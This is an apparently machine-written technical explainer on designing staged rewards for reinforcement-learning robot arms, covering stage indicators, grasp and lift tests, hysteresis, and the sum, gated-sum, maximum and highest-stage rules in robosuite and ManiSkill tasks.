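# Stage indicators and stage skipping in rewards for multi-step robot manipulation

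## What a staged reward is and how it pays the robot

In robot learning, a staged reward is a scoring rule that splits a task into phases and rewards the robot according to how far it has got. Engineers use staged rewards mostly for manipulation, which means picking up and moving objects, and mostly in simulation, where a program can look up the position of every object and check whether the fingers touch it. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, a program returns a number after each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers stage the reward because a robot rewarded only for finishing the task will usually never finish it by accident, and so has nothing to learn from.

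In a typical task, an arm must reach for a can, grasp it, lift it and put it in a bin. robosuite, a software package for simulating robot arms, calls this task PickPlaceCan. Its documentation lists the stages as reaching, grasping, lifting and hovering (bringing the lifted can over to the bin). By default, an attempt lasts 1,000 time steps at 20 commands a second, or 50 seconds of simulated time. Unless the user switches on the staged version, the reward is 1 when the can is in its bin and 0 otherwise.

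### The basic terms

The state is the full description of the simulated world at one time step, including the arm's joint angles and speeds and the can's position and orientation. An action is the command the arm receives at that step. For example, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, controlled a simulated arm with four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now nearly always a neural network. The agent is the learner that follows the policy and improves it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end.

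Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the 200th step adds only about 0.14 to the return, while a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Most problems with staged rewards arise because the algorithm maximises this sum over time, and putting a can in the bin counts only through the rewards it adds to the sum.

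### Why success alone is a poor teacher

An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose, with invented odds, that the arm reaches the can in 1 episode out of 10. Once there, it grasps the can properly 1 time in 1,000, then lifts it 1 time in 10, then drops it into the bin 1 time in 100. The arm would then succeed once in 10 million episodes, or about 16 years of simulated time. Simulators run many copies of a task at once and faster than real time, so those 16 years would take much less real time, but one success is far too few to learn from.

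The grasp is the hardest step in real experiments too. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a technique that relabels failed episodes as though the object's final position had been the target. With a success-or-nothing reward, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to push, slide or pick and place objects, while the new technique learned all three tasks. But half of the pick-and-place training episodes began with the block already in the gripper, as Nair and colleagues point out. When they removed that head start, the technique failed at picking and placing altogether, and it scored 0% at stacking even two blocks. Random actions almost never produce a grasp, so relabelling has almost no grasps to reinforce.

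Newer algorithms still learn poorly when the reward is given only for success. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from scratch on PickCube, a simulated task of picking up a cube. The agents succeeded 1% of the time with the success-only reward and 96% of the time with a hand-written reward that gave guidance at every step.

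A reward for success alone can be enough if the robot already completes the task occasionally. Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *RL Token* (2026) improves such a model using only a human's verdict of success or failure at the end of each episode. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on the starting point. It tested a model of this kind on 57 altered versions of tasks the model knew, and the model never succeeded on 27 of them. Success-only training then produced some successes on 10 of the 27 and left 17 at zero. When the model first learned from 50 machine-made demonstrations per task, the same training left none of the 27 at zero.

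Demonstrations and staged rewards are both ways to bridge the gap. The case for staged rewards is strongest when training starts from scratch or from a policy that never succeeds.

### Stages, indicators and the semi-sparse reward

A stage is one phase of the task, such as reaching or grasping. A stage indicator is a yes-or-no test of whether the task is now in a given stage or has completed it, such as whether both fingers are touching the can or whether the can is more than some height above the table. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) point out in *DrS* that such tests are easy to write. For a task of opening a cabinet door, the hand-written reward they compare against has more than 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms, while their method needs two yes-or-no functions, which test whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough. The robot needs the indicators only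 during training, not when it runs the finished policy.

The simplest reward that uses indicators gives the robot the stage number at every step. Mu and colleagues call it the semi-sparse reward. In the can example, the reward is 0 until the gripper reaches the can, 1 when it is at the can, 2 when it holds the can, 3 when the can is off the table and 4 when the can is in the bin. With the invented odds from before, the arm gets some reward in 1 episode out of 10 and a reward for grasping in 1 out of 10,000. If only success were rewarded, it would get a reward in 1 episode out of 10 million.

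That helps, though often not enough, because the semi-sparse reward is flat between one stage and the next. An arm at the can gets a reward of 1 whether its fingers are nearly around the can or pointing at the ceiling, so each stage is a small success-only problem. Mu and colleagues found that agents had limited success with this reward in the training time allowed across three families of simulated tasks (picking and placing, turning taps, opening cabinet doors). Yang and colleagues found a milder effect on two easier tasks, opening a window and pressing a button. Agents that received only the stage number, divided by the number of stages, learned markedly later and less consistently from run to run, though they eventually reached a high success rate on the window task.

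The usual fix is to add a within-stage term, a reward that varies smoothly inside a stage. While the arm is reaching, this could be 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the gripper to the can and D is that distance at the start. The term rises from 0 towards 1 as the gripper approaches the can. The choice of D matters. *STARE-VLA* (2025) scales the distance by the object's size and uses the same length as the threshold at which reaching ends and grasping begins, so that the smooth term and the indicator share one definition of "near".

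The within-stage term also has to stay small. If hovering perfectly beside the can earned more reward than holding it a little clumsily, the arm could get more reward by never closing its fingers. Both Mu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues therefore scale the term so that the reward in one stage cannot exceed the reward in the next.

### Paying for staying and paying for arriving

The semi-sparse reward is a per-step stage reward, which the robot receives at every time step while the indicator is true. Per-step stage rewards also appear as parts of larger rewards. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), for example, includes the robot's current stage number as one of many weighted terms.

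An entry bonus, by contrast, rewards the robot once, when the indicator turns true, and not for staying in the stage. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) uses one to reward the transition from approaching an object to grasping it.

Per-step rewards and entry bonuses reward very different behaviour, even though both attach a number to a stage. Suppose the gripper has just closed on the can at step 100, with 900 steps remaining. Lifting the can will take 20 more steps, and carrying it to the bin another 80. The per-step reward and the entry bonus both equal the stage number, which is 2 for a grasp, 3 for a lift and 4 for the bin. The table shows the total undiscounted reward the arm receives from this point on.

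| What the arm does next | Per-step stage reward | Entry bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the can and does nothing else | 900 × 2 = 1,800 | 0 |
| Finishes, and the episode ends there | 20 × 2 + 80 × 3 + 4 = 284 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Finishes, and the episode runs on | 20 × 2 + 80 × 3 + 800 × 4 = 3,480 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Lets go and grasps again every 20 steps | 45 × (10 × 2 + 10 × 1) = 1,350 | 45 × 2 = 90 |

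With the per-step reward, an arm that finishes the job ends the episode and gives up most of the reward it could have earned. An arm that does nothing earns more than six times as much. Staying in an intermediate stage because it earns more than trying to finish is called stalling. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the difference to roughly 200 for doing nothing and 173 for finishing.

If the episode continues after success, finishing the task can again earn more than holding still, but only if the arm succeeds often enough. If a failed attempt means that the can rolls out of reach just before the bin and the arm earns no more reward, the expected reward for an attempt is 280 plus 3,200 times the chance of success. This exceeds the reward for holding still only if that chance is above 47.5%, and a half-trained arm's chance may well be lower.

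For towers of four or more blocks, Nair and colleagues used a per-step reward that rose by one for each block in its place. Without an extra training term that pushed the policy to imitate human demonstrations, the agent learned to add a single block and then paused. They attribute the pause to the risk that placing the next block would knock over one that was already earning reward. They did only two training runs per method on four blocks, so this is weak evidence, but the same behavior follows from the reward arithmetic.

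The entry bonus prevents stalling, because the arm earns nothing for holding the can. But an arm that opens its fingers and closes them again collects the grasp bonus a second time. After 45 rounds it has 90 points, while an arm that completes the task has 7 (last row of the table). A loop that collects reward each time round without advancing the task is called a reward cycle. Discounting at 0.99 does not remove this one either, since the looping arm still gets about 9 points and the arm that completes the task gets about 4. The per-step reward gives the arm no reason to let go, because the arm earns less while its fingers are open.

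### Rewards that depend on the past

One obvious fix for the cycle is to give the grasp bonus only the first time, but that reward may not be Markovian. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, a definition that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and *Reward Machines* (2020) share. The semi-sparse reward is Markovian, and so is the plain entry bonus, which only compares the grasp indicator in one state with the indicator in the next. A first-grasp bonus also depends on whether the arm has grasped the can before, which the state may not record. Suppose two episodes are at step 300, each with the can upright on the table, the gripper open above it and everything at rest. In one, the arm held the can at step 150 and put it back; in the other, it has never touched the can. The two states are identical, but the next grasp should earn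 the bonus only in the second episode, so no function of state, action and next state can give the right reward in both. A designer can make the reward Markovian by adding a flag to the state that switches on at the first grasp, and a reward machine is a formal way to keep that kind of memory. Tasks that need it are probably common. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) observes that people naturally describe many tasks as a series of milestones, each with its own reward, and suggests that tasks whose reward depends on history may be more the norm than the exception.

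### What the designer has to decide

The designer's choices come in a fairly natural order, starting with how to detect each stage. The indicator for a grasp, for example, must be true when the arm holds the can and false when it only brushes against it. The designer then decides whether the stages' rewards add up, gate one another, or are compared so that only the highest counts. The next choices are whether the arm keeps its credit for the grasp if the can slips, and whether the stages must happen in order or an arm that knocks the can straight into the bin has also done the job. Finally, the designer needs to test the result with a success test kept separate from the reward, because under the per-step reward above, an arm that never puts a can in the bin scores 1,800 from the grasp onwards, while an arm that puts the can in the bin and stops scores 284.

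## Detecting the current stage from the simulator's state

A stage indicator is usually a few lines of code that compare numbers from the simulator with thresholds. These numbers come from the privileged state, which is the exact object positions, speeds and contact forces that a simulator stores and a real robot cannot read directly. A typical example is *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, from the robot manipulation simulator ManiSkill. Each ManiSkill task has an "evaluate" function that recomputes the indicators from the current state. In PickCube, an arm must bring a cube to a marked point up to 30 cm above the table. The function returns four yes-or-no values: whether the cube is at the goal, whether the arm is still, whether the gripper holds the cube, and whether the task is done.

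Most pick-and-place tasks use one or more of six tests. The table gives a published version of each, and some of these versions come from two more tasks. In StackCube, from ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, the arm must put one 4 cm cube on another and let go. In TwoArmLift, from robosuite, two arms lift a pot by its handles.

| Indicator | What the test measures | A published version |
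|---|---|---|
| Reached | Distance from gripper to object | Within one side length of the cube (*STARE-VLA*) |
| Grasped | Contact between the object and each finger | Both finger pads touch the object (robosuite) |
| Lifted | Height above the table | Pot more than 10 cm above the table (TwoArmLift) |
| Placed | Distance from object to goal | Within 2.5 cm (PickCube) |
| At rest | Speed of the arm or the object | Arm joints under 0.2 radians per second (PickCube); cube under 1 cm and 0.5 radians per second (StackCube) |
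| Released | No grasp, or an open gripper | Cube not grasped (StackCube) |

The reach test is the simplest, but its result depends on which two points the designer measures between. One is nearly always the tool centre point, midway between the fingertips. If the other is the object's centre, a threshold of 4 cm works for a 4 cm cube but fails for a 15 cm bar, because a gripper grasping the bar near one end is about 7 cm from its centre. robosuite's distance function can therefore also measure the distance to a named point on the object, such as a handle.

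### Testing for a grasp

Simulators can infer from contact whether the gripper holds an object, since no single number in their state records this. The default check in robosuite's *Environment* is true if both finger pads touch the object, however lightly and from whatever direction. ManiSkill's *Advanced Features* describes a similar check for two-finger grippers, which computes the contact force between each finger and the object. ManiSkill's check can also run without a named object, but it is then true if the gripper holds anything, which makes it the wrong indicator for a table with several objects.

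Contact on both sides is not yet a hold. To keep an object from slipping, friction at the two fingers has to carry its weight:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is each finger's pressing force, μ is the friction coefficient, m is the object's mass and g is gravitational acceleration. A 4 cm cube with the density of water has a mass of 64 grams. With μ = 0.3, ManiSkill's default, each finger must press with at least 1.05 newtons to hold it. A test that checks only for contact would pass at 0.01 newtons, even though the cube would slide out of the fingers.

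Requiring a minimum force per finger closes much of this gap, but no single threshold suits every object. A threshold of 0.5 newtons, for example, is too low for the cube above and too high for some lighter or rougher objects. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026), which measures whether robots damage the objects they handle, lists the force each jaw needs for lifting as 0.098 newtons for a walnut, 0.152 for a strawberry, 0.425 for an egg and 0.627 for a boiled potato. The 0.5-newton threshold would miss a grasp just firm enough to lift any of the first three. This matters most when the designer wants the robot to be gentle, because the reward would train the robot to squeeze harder until the indicator turned true.

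Checking the angle of the contact force helps with a different error. If the gripper comes down on top of the cube, both fingers may press hard on it without holding it. The force is then vertical, at 90 degrees to the fingers' closing direction. Requiring an angle of at most, say, 85 degrees between the two directions rules this out while still allowing for fingers that meet a slanted surface.

Contact tests can also miss real grasps. *HACMan++* (2024), a method that assembles manipulation from ready-made movements, uses a grasp indicator to decide which movements are available. When its gripper lifted an object by the corner, the simulator sometimes registered contact on only one fingertip. *HACMan++* therefore also counts an object as grasped if it is above the table by at least twice its largest dimension. This detects the corner grasps, but it would also count an object in mid-air after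 a throw. *HANDFUL* (2026), which studies hands with several fingers, counts an object as still held if it is off the table and every grasping finger is within 7 cm of the object's centre, without checking contacts.

Physics settings also affect grasp detection. ManiSkill's physics engine makes 15 passes by default to solve for the contact forces at each step, and a comment in the configuration recommends 20 or more for tasks that need stable grasps. Some simulators let the designer avoid relying on friction to hold objects. BEHAVIOR, a simulation benchmark of household tasks, has a "sticky" mode that attaches any object that touches the fingers, an "assisted" mode that attaches only objects between the fingers, and a "physical" mode that relies on friction. In sticky mode, touching an object means holding it, so a grasp indicator is easy to write, but a policy trained that way doesn't need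 to learn how hard to squeeze.

### Height, position and speed

A height test usually passes in more situations than the designer has in mind. TwoArmLift is meant to end with a level pot, but its success test checks only that the pot is 10 cm above the table. Its reward also checks that the pot has not tilted by more than 30 degrees. A pot tilted by 40 degrees and 11 cm above the table therefore passes the success test but earns a reward of zero. Such cases make the success and reward curves disagree during training.

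An object's height also depends on where on the object it is measured. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) introduced RGB-stacking, a benchmark in which an arm stacks a red object of varying shape on a blue one while a green one gets in the way. One of the red objects is 15 cm long, so its centre is at 7.5 cm when it stands upright on the basket floor. The lifting term in the paper's staged reward starts at 5.5 cm and reaches its maximum at 10 cm, so closing the gripper on the upright object would earn the arm 44% of that term before any lifting. Measuring at the underside can also mislead, because an arm can raise a brick's underside by flipping the brick over.

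A thrown object also passes the height test. A can that rises to 10 cm above the threshold and falls back stays above it for 2√(2 × 0.1/9.81), or 0.29 seconds. At 20 steps per second, the can counts as lifted for five or six steps. Requiring the grasp indicator to be true at the same time rules out this case.

Speed thresholds tend to allow more motion than they seem to. In PickCube, the arm counts as still if its joints turn at less than 0.2 radians per second. The arm's base is about 60 cm from the middle of the table, so turning the base joint just below this limit moves the gripper there at around 12 cm per second. At that speed, the cube takes 0.4 seconds, or eight steps, to cross the region within 2.5 cm of the goal. An arm that sweeps the cube through the goal without stopping can pass the success test for those eight steps, which is enough if the test only has to be true at some point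 in the episode. The test doesn't require a grasp either, so the arm can also succeed by pushing the cube to a goal that is close to the table.

StackCube measures the speed of the cube instead of the arm. Its rotation limit of 0.5 radians per second is generous for an object at rest. According to a code comment, the simulator gives a rather high angular velocity on a GPU even when the cube is not really rotating. The threshold has to allow for this error in the privileged state, since a stricter limit would presumably reject good stacks.

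The position test in StackCube shows why designers combine conditions. It allows the upper cube's centre to be up to 3.3 cm to the side of the lower one's, which is half the diagonal of a 4 cm square plus 5 mm. But if the offset is along one side, the cube topples beyond 2 cm. On its own, the test would be true for a cube held 3 cm off centre, even though the cube would fall when the gripper opened. The task therefore also requires the cube to be at rest and not grasped. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.place_sphere* is stricter about position, with tolerances of 5 mm for a ball that must sit in a small bin. According to its written description, the robot must be still at the end, but the code checks whether the ball is still, not the robot.

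A cube can also be "not grasped" without having been released. If the grasp test requires contact with both fingers, a cube leaning against one finger counts as not grasped, even though it may fall when that finger moves away.

### One task, two success tests

RGB-stacking has one success test for the simulator and another for the real robot, and the difference between them is a reasonable measure of how much privileged state helps.

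| Condition | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance between the two centres | At most 5 cm | Under 3 cm |
| Red object's centre above the blue one's | At least 2 cm | More than 2.5 cm |
| Support | Red touches blue, and does not touch the basket | Not tested |
| Release | Red does not touch the robot | Gripper fully open |

In the simulator, contact is the main evidence that the objects are stacked. If the red object touches the blue one but neither the robot nor the basket, it is very likely resting on top, so the position limits can be wide. Lee and colleagues give this reason for the 5 cm radius. Wide limits matter for long or slanted objects, whose centres may be far apart even in a good stack.

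On the real robot, three calibrated cameras provide the positions. Software picks out the red, green and blue regions in each image, finds the centre of each and triangulates its position. This gives one point per object but no orientation or contact information, so the stage indicators use a tighter radius and the gripper's opening instead.

The contact-free test used on the robot and the contact-based test used in the simulator can disagree in either direction. A stack with its centres 4 cm apart can pass in the simulator but must fail on the robot. If the arm stacks the red object on the green one and the green one on the blue one, the real test can pass because it sets no upper limit on height, but the simulated test fails because red does not touch blue. Part of a gap between simulated and real success rates may therefore come from the tests rather than the policy. The best way to check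 is to run both tests in the simulator and count how often they disagree.

Lee and colleagues count a stack only if it exists at the end of the 20-second episode, to exclude cases where the red object is briefly above the blue one and then falls off.

### Flicker, two thresholds and a minimum duration

When a measured value hovers near a threshold, the indicator can switch on and off repeatedly. The cause may be camera noise, fingers vibrating against the object, or a slow-moving arm. One remedy is hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold to switch the indicator on than to switch it off. Another is a minimum duration, which requires the condition to hold for several steps in a row before the indicator turns true.

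Suppose a can counts as lifted when it is above 4.0 cm. With hysteresis, the indicator turns on above 4.5 cm and off below 3.5 cm. With a minimum duration, the indicator turns on once the can has been above 4.0 cm for three steps in a row, and turns off at the first step below 4.0 cm. The trace shows invented heights over 11 steps, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
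|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| One threshold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hysteresis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three steps in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one threshold, the indicator turns on four times, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 10. If the arm earns an entry bonus of 3 points for lifting, it collects 12 points for one wobbly lift. With either remedy, it collects 3.

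The remedies solve different problems, and a designer can combine them. Hysteresis handles wobble if the gap between the thresholds is wider than the noise, but it doesn't exclude the thrown can, which clears both thresholds. A minimum duration of ten steps would exclude the throw, but it would also delay the reward for every real lift by almost half a second, and in the form above the indicator still turns off at the first bad reading.

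Hysteresis and a minimum duration both make the indicator depend on the past. With hysteresis, the indicator is false at step 6 and true at step 10, even though the can is at exactly 4.3 cm both times. A reward that uses the indicator is no longer Markovian unless the state also includes the indicator's previous value (for hysteresis) or the number of steps counted so far (for a minimum duration).

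Working robot software uses both ideas. In dm_robotics.panda, a control package for the Panda arm, the gripper counts as ready only after its finger speed has stayed below a tolerance for a set number of consecutive samples, and one fast sample resets the count. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026) describes signals for a person who steers a robot hand remotely, and extends the two-threshold idea by using different measures to detect the start and loss of a grasp. A grasp begins when the total force on the fingertips exceeds a threshold. The software then tracks the number of contact points. Below one level the object is slipping, and at a lower level it has left the gripper. Force alone would be a poor sign of loss because an object can slip when the grip is too strong as well as when it is too weak.

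### Who sees the indicator

The reward always uses the indicator. Whether the learner sees it too is a separate decision, and there are two places to put it.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. This second network estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, which helps the algorithm judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value function is not needed after training, so it can take contacts and exact positions from the simulator as inputs even if the policy works only from cameras. This helps most when the images are ambiguous. A can between two fingers may look the same a millimetre before contact and just after it, even though the expected reward is very different.

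The policy can also receive the stage indicator. PickCube includes the grasp indicator in the policy's observation, even when the policy otherwise works from images and does not receive the cube's position. PlaceSphere does the same but StackCube does not, so results on these tasks are not quite comparable as tests of learning from camera images. AI Habitat's `IsHoldingSensor` class likewise gives the agent a yes-or-no reading of whether it is holding something.

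A policy that relies on such a reading needs a substitute for it on a real robot. According to a comment in the PickCube code, people usually check whether the gripper can close fully; if it can't, something is between the fingers. tue-robotics' *robot_smach_states.manipulation.active_grasp_detector* implements a more active version, in which the robot closes its gripper slightly and compares the finger position before and after. This method cannot tell whether the gripper is holding a small or thin object, according to its documentation. Gripper-based tests also do not identify the object, and they react later than a contact test because the fingers must first stop moving. It therefore seems wise to train the policy on the same gripper-based test, computed in the simulator, and keep the contact-based test for the reward.

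An alternative is to train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning from privileged state, then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's actions using only what the real robot will observe. Genesis World's *Manipulation with two-stage training* is a small worked example from the physics simulator's documentation. The teacher gets 14 numbers that describe where the gripper and a box are, and trains in 2,048 simulated scenes at once. The student gets two 64-by-64-pixel camera images and trains in only 10 scenes at once, because rendering the images is now the slow part. The student never uses the reward, so stage indicators don't have to be computable from its images. The policies learn only to approach the box, and a fixed script closes the gripper and lifts.

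Lee and colleagues used the same scheme for the whole stacking task and found that training from state was much faster than training from images. To train the student, they let it act in the simulator and recorded what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. Training the student to copy the teacher's own episodes worked worse, because a student that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations the teacher never showed it.

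The indicators were used again when the student was improved with data from real robots. Each real episode needed a success signal, which the camera-based test with the 3 cm radius provided. The student never received the tracked positions, but the sensor readings available to it included the gripper's own grasp detector, which distinguishes a grasp from no grasp and works the same way with or without a simulator.

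## Combining the stages: sum, gated sum, maximum or highest stage

At each time step, the indicators give a yes or no for every stage, and most stages also have a within-stage term. Learning requires a single reward value, and most published rewards use one of four rules to combine these numbers into one. In the formulas below, r₁ to r_K are the reward terms for stages 1 to K. The indicator I_k equals 1 if the robot has completed stage k and 0 otherwise.

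| Rule | Reward at one step | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K | Lift (robosuite) |
| Gated sum | r₁ + I₁r₂ + I₂r₃ + … | PickCube (ManiSkill) |
| Maximum | max(r₁, r₂, …, r_K) | PickPlace (robosuite) |
| Highest stage | b_k + r_k, where k is the latest stage reached and b_k is a fixed base for it | StackCube (ManiSkill) |

All four examples also replace the result with a fixed amount when the success test passes.

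### The ordering condition

A clumsy grasp has to earn at least as much as a perfect hover, because nearly every grasp early in training is clumsy. To check a whole reward for this, compare the worst case of each stage with the best case of the one before. If L_k is the lowest reward the robot can receive at a step in stage k, and U_k the highest, the condition is

L_{k+1} ≥ U_k for every k.

Since U_k is at least L_k, the inequalities chain together, so no step in an earlier stage earns more than a step in a later one. For the highest-stage rule, the condition means that the gap between consecutive bases must be at least as large as the range of the within-stage term. For a sum, the bonus for entering a stage must be at least as large as the most the earlier terms can lose.

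A weaker condition is that the reward must not drop when the robot moves from one stage to the next. Some rewards that work well meet only this weaker condition. Both conditions compare rewards at single steps, so if success ends the episode, an arm can still earn more in total by hovering than by finishing the task.

### Plain sums

In robosuite's Lift task, an arm must pick up a cube. Reaching earns between 0 and 1, grasping adds 0.25, and lifting adds 1. Success therefore earns 2.25, the sum of the three maxima.

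Lift fails the ordering condition at the grasp. An arm hovering with open fingers exactly at the cube's centre earns 1.0, while an arm that grasps the cube off centre earns 0.25 plus its reduced reaching term. If that term is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a grasp more than 2.6 cm off centre earns less than the perfect hover. Fingers can hardly hold a small cube that far from its centre, so the failure has little effect in Lift. With a 15 cm bar, however, a grasp near one end, 7 cm from the centre, would earn only 0.65. Lift meets the weaker condition, because closing the fingers without moving the hand always adds 0.25.

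robosuite's Door task shows a safer sum. Reaching the handle and turning it earn at most 0.25 each, and opening the door earns 1.0, so the two terms together can never compete with success.

Plain weighted sums are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) adds an approach term (the negative distance to the object), a grasp term and a transport term, with hand-set weights to balance their magnitudes. This balance roughly meets the minimum for the ordering condition, which is that the grasp bonus must be at least as large as the whole range of the approach term. A margin requires a larger bonus.

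### The maximum

PickPlace, the task family that includes the can and the bin, uses the largest of four terms:

- Reaching earns 0 to 0.1, depending on the distance between the gripper and the nearest object.
- Grasping earns 0.35.
- Lifting earns 0.35 to 0.5, rising with height, and only if the arm holds the object.
- Hovering earns 0.5 to 0.7, rising as the object nears the bin, and only if the object is off the table.

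An object in its bin earns 1.0. A later stage never earns less than an earlier one, though there are ties where lifting and hovering begin. The ties look deliberate, since they let the reward rise smoothly as the can leaves the table. The reward jumps from 0.1 to 0.35 at the grasp and from 0.7 to 1.0 at success. robosuite's NutAssembly, in which the arm puts nuts on pegs, uses the same four ranges.

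These numbers work only with a maximum. If a designer added the four terms instead, the arm would earn 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.65 per step for a perfect hover, compared with 1.0 for a can in the bin. Any hover would earn it at least 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.5 = 1.20. A well-trained arm would therefore never drop the can in the bin, because it would lose reward when it did.

With the maximum, a new term can never lower the reward, because the old terms are still included. But if the ranges overlap, a new term may have no effect. Suppose reaching in PickPlace could earn 1.0, as it does in Lift. The arm would then gain no reward from grasping, lifting, hovering or even finishing, because none of them earns more than 1.0.

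A maximum also needs gates inside its terms. If the hovering term did not require the can to be lifted, an arm would receive a reward of 0.5 or more before doing anything when the can started beside the bin. With gates and ordered ranges, the maximum gives the same reward as the highest-stage rule.

robosuite's Stack task, in which an arm puts one cube on another, takes the maximum over three groups and adds terms within each group. The first group is reaching (up to 0.25) plus grasping (0.25), the second is lifting (1) plus aligning the cubes (up to 0.5), and the third is a finished stack (2). The groups earn at most 0.5, then 1 to 1.5, then 2, so they are in order. The first group is also in order internally, because the grasp bonus equals the full range of the reaching term. That makes it a repaired version of Lift, where the bonus is only a quarter of the range.

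### The gated sum

In PickCube, where the arm brings a cube to a marked point, ManiSkill adds four terms, each at most 1:

R = reach + G + G × place + P × still

G is 1 if the gripper holds the cube, and P is 1 if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal. The reach and place terms are both 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from the gripper to the cube for reaching and from the cube to the goal for placing. The last term is 1 − tanh(5v), where v is the overall joint speed. On success, the code replaces the sum with 5.

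| Situation | Reach | Grasp | Place | Still | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 1 cm from the cube's centre, fingers open | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Cube held 20 cm from the goal | 0.95 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 2.19 |
| Cube held 5 cm from the goal | 0.95 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Cube held 2 cm from the goal, one joint turning at 0.5 radians per second | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.86 |
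| The same, with the arm still | | | | | 5 |

The gate on the place term matters because the cube sometimes starts close to the goal. If the cube started 5 cm from the goal, an ungated term would give the arm a reward of 0.76 before it moved, and more for pushing the cube closer along the table. With the gate, pushing the cube earns no extra reward until it is within 2.5 cm of the goal.

The formula allows a sum of up to 4, but the reward for an unfinished task is at most about 3.24. As long as any joint turns faster than 0.2 radians per second, the last term is below 1 − tanh(1), or about 0.24. Once all the joints are slower than that, the task has succeeded and the reward is 5. The final jump is therefore at least about 1.76, although the formula suggests a minimum of 1.

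The order between reaching and grasping holds, with a tie at 1. The condition fails in theory between carrying the cube and having it at the goal, because the reach term could drop from 1 to 0. In practice, a gripper holding a 4 cm cube is within about 2 cm of its centre, so the reach term can drop by only about 0.1.

Gates cause problems when they multiply a penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 − δ when the robot violates a safety constraint. This would shrink penalties too, so the penalty for wasting power would be smallest when the robot was violating a constraint. The paper therefore requires every reward term to be zero or positive. Stage gates have the same problem. If a designer subtracted 0.5 for jerky motion only while the arm held the cube, the robot could avoid the penalty by not grasping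 the cube.

### The highest stage

ManiSkill's StackCube computes a reward for the first stage and then overwrites it as later indicators become true. The first-stage reward is 2 × (1 − tanh(5d)), where d is the distance from the gripper to the upper cube. If the gripper holds that cube, the reward becomes 4 plus a place term of up to 1. If the upper cube is in position on the lower one, the reward becomes 6 plus the average of a release term and a stillness term. If the task succeeds, the reward becomes 8.

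The release term is the gripper's current opening divided by its maximum opening, and it becomes 1 once the gripper lets go. When a gripper that opens to 8 cm holds a 4 cm cube, the term is 0.5, so an arm that holds the cube motionless in position earns 6 + (0.5 + 1)/2 = 6.75. The arm earns 8 if it lets go and the cube stays in place.

| Reward | Lowest to highest reward in each stage | Ordering condition |
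|---|---|---|
| Lift | Reach 0–1; grasp 0.25–1.25; success 2.25 | Fails at the grasp |
| PickPlace | Reach 0–0.1; grasp 0.35; lift 0.35–0.5; hover 0.5–0.7; success 1 | Holds, with ties at the lift and the hover |
| Stack | Reach 0–0.25; grasp 0.25–0.5; lift 1–1.5; success 2 | Holds, with a tie at the grasp |
| PickCube | Reach 0–1; grasp 1–2.88; held at the goal 1.88–3.24; success 5 | Fails on paper at the goal, by about 0.1 in practice |
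| StackCube | Reach 0–2; grasp 4–5; cube on cube 6–7; success 8 | Holds, with gaps of 1 or 2 |

The gaps in StackCube let a designer change a within-stage term without rechecking the whole reward. They also make mistakes in the indicators more harmful. A cube held 3 cm off centre passes StackCube's position test but falls once released. It earns 6.75 while the arm holds it, compared with 5 for the best carrying position.

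Yang and colleagues number K stages from 0 and set the reward to k/K + p/K, where k is the current stage and p is progress within it, from 0 to 1. Success earns 1. With four stages, the first covers rewards from 0 to 0.25 and the last covers 0.75 to 1. The end of each stage earns the same as the start of the next, which only just satisfies the condition. Full progress in the last stage also earns as much as success, so the final step towards success may add almost nothing.

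### What each rule teaches

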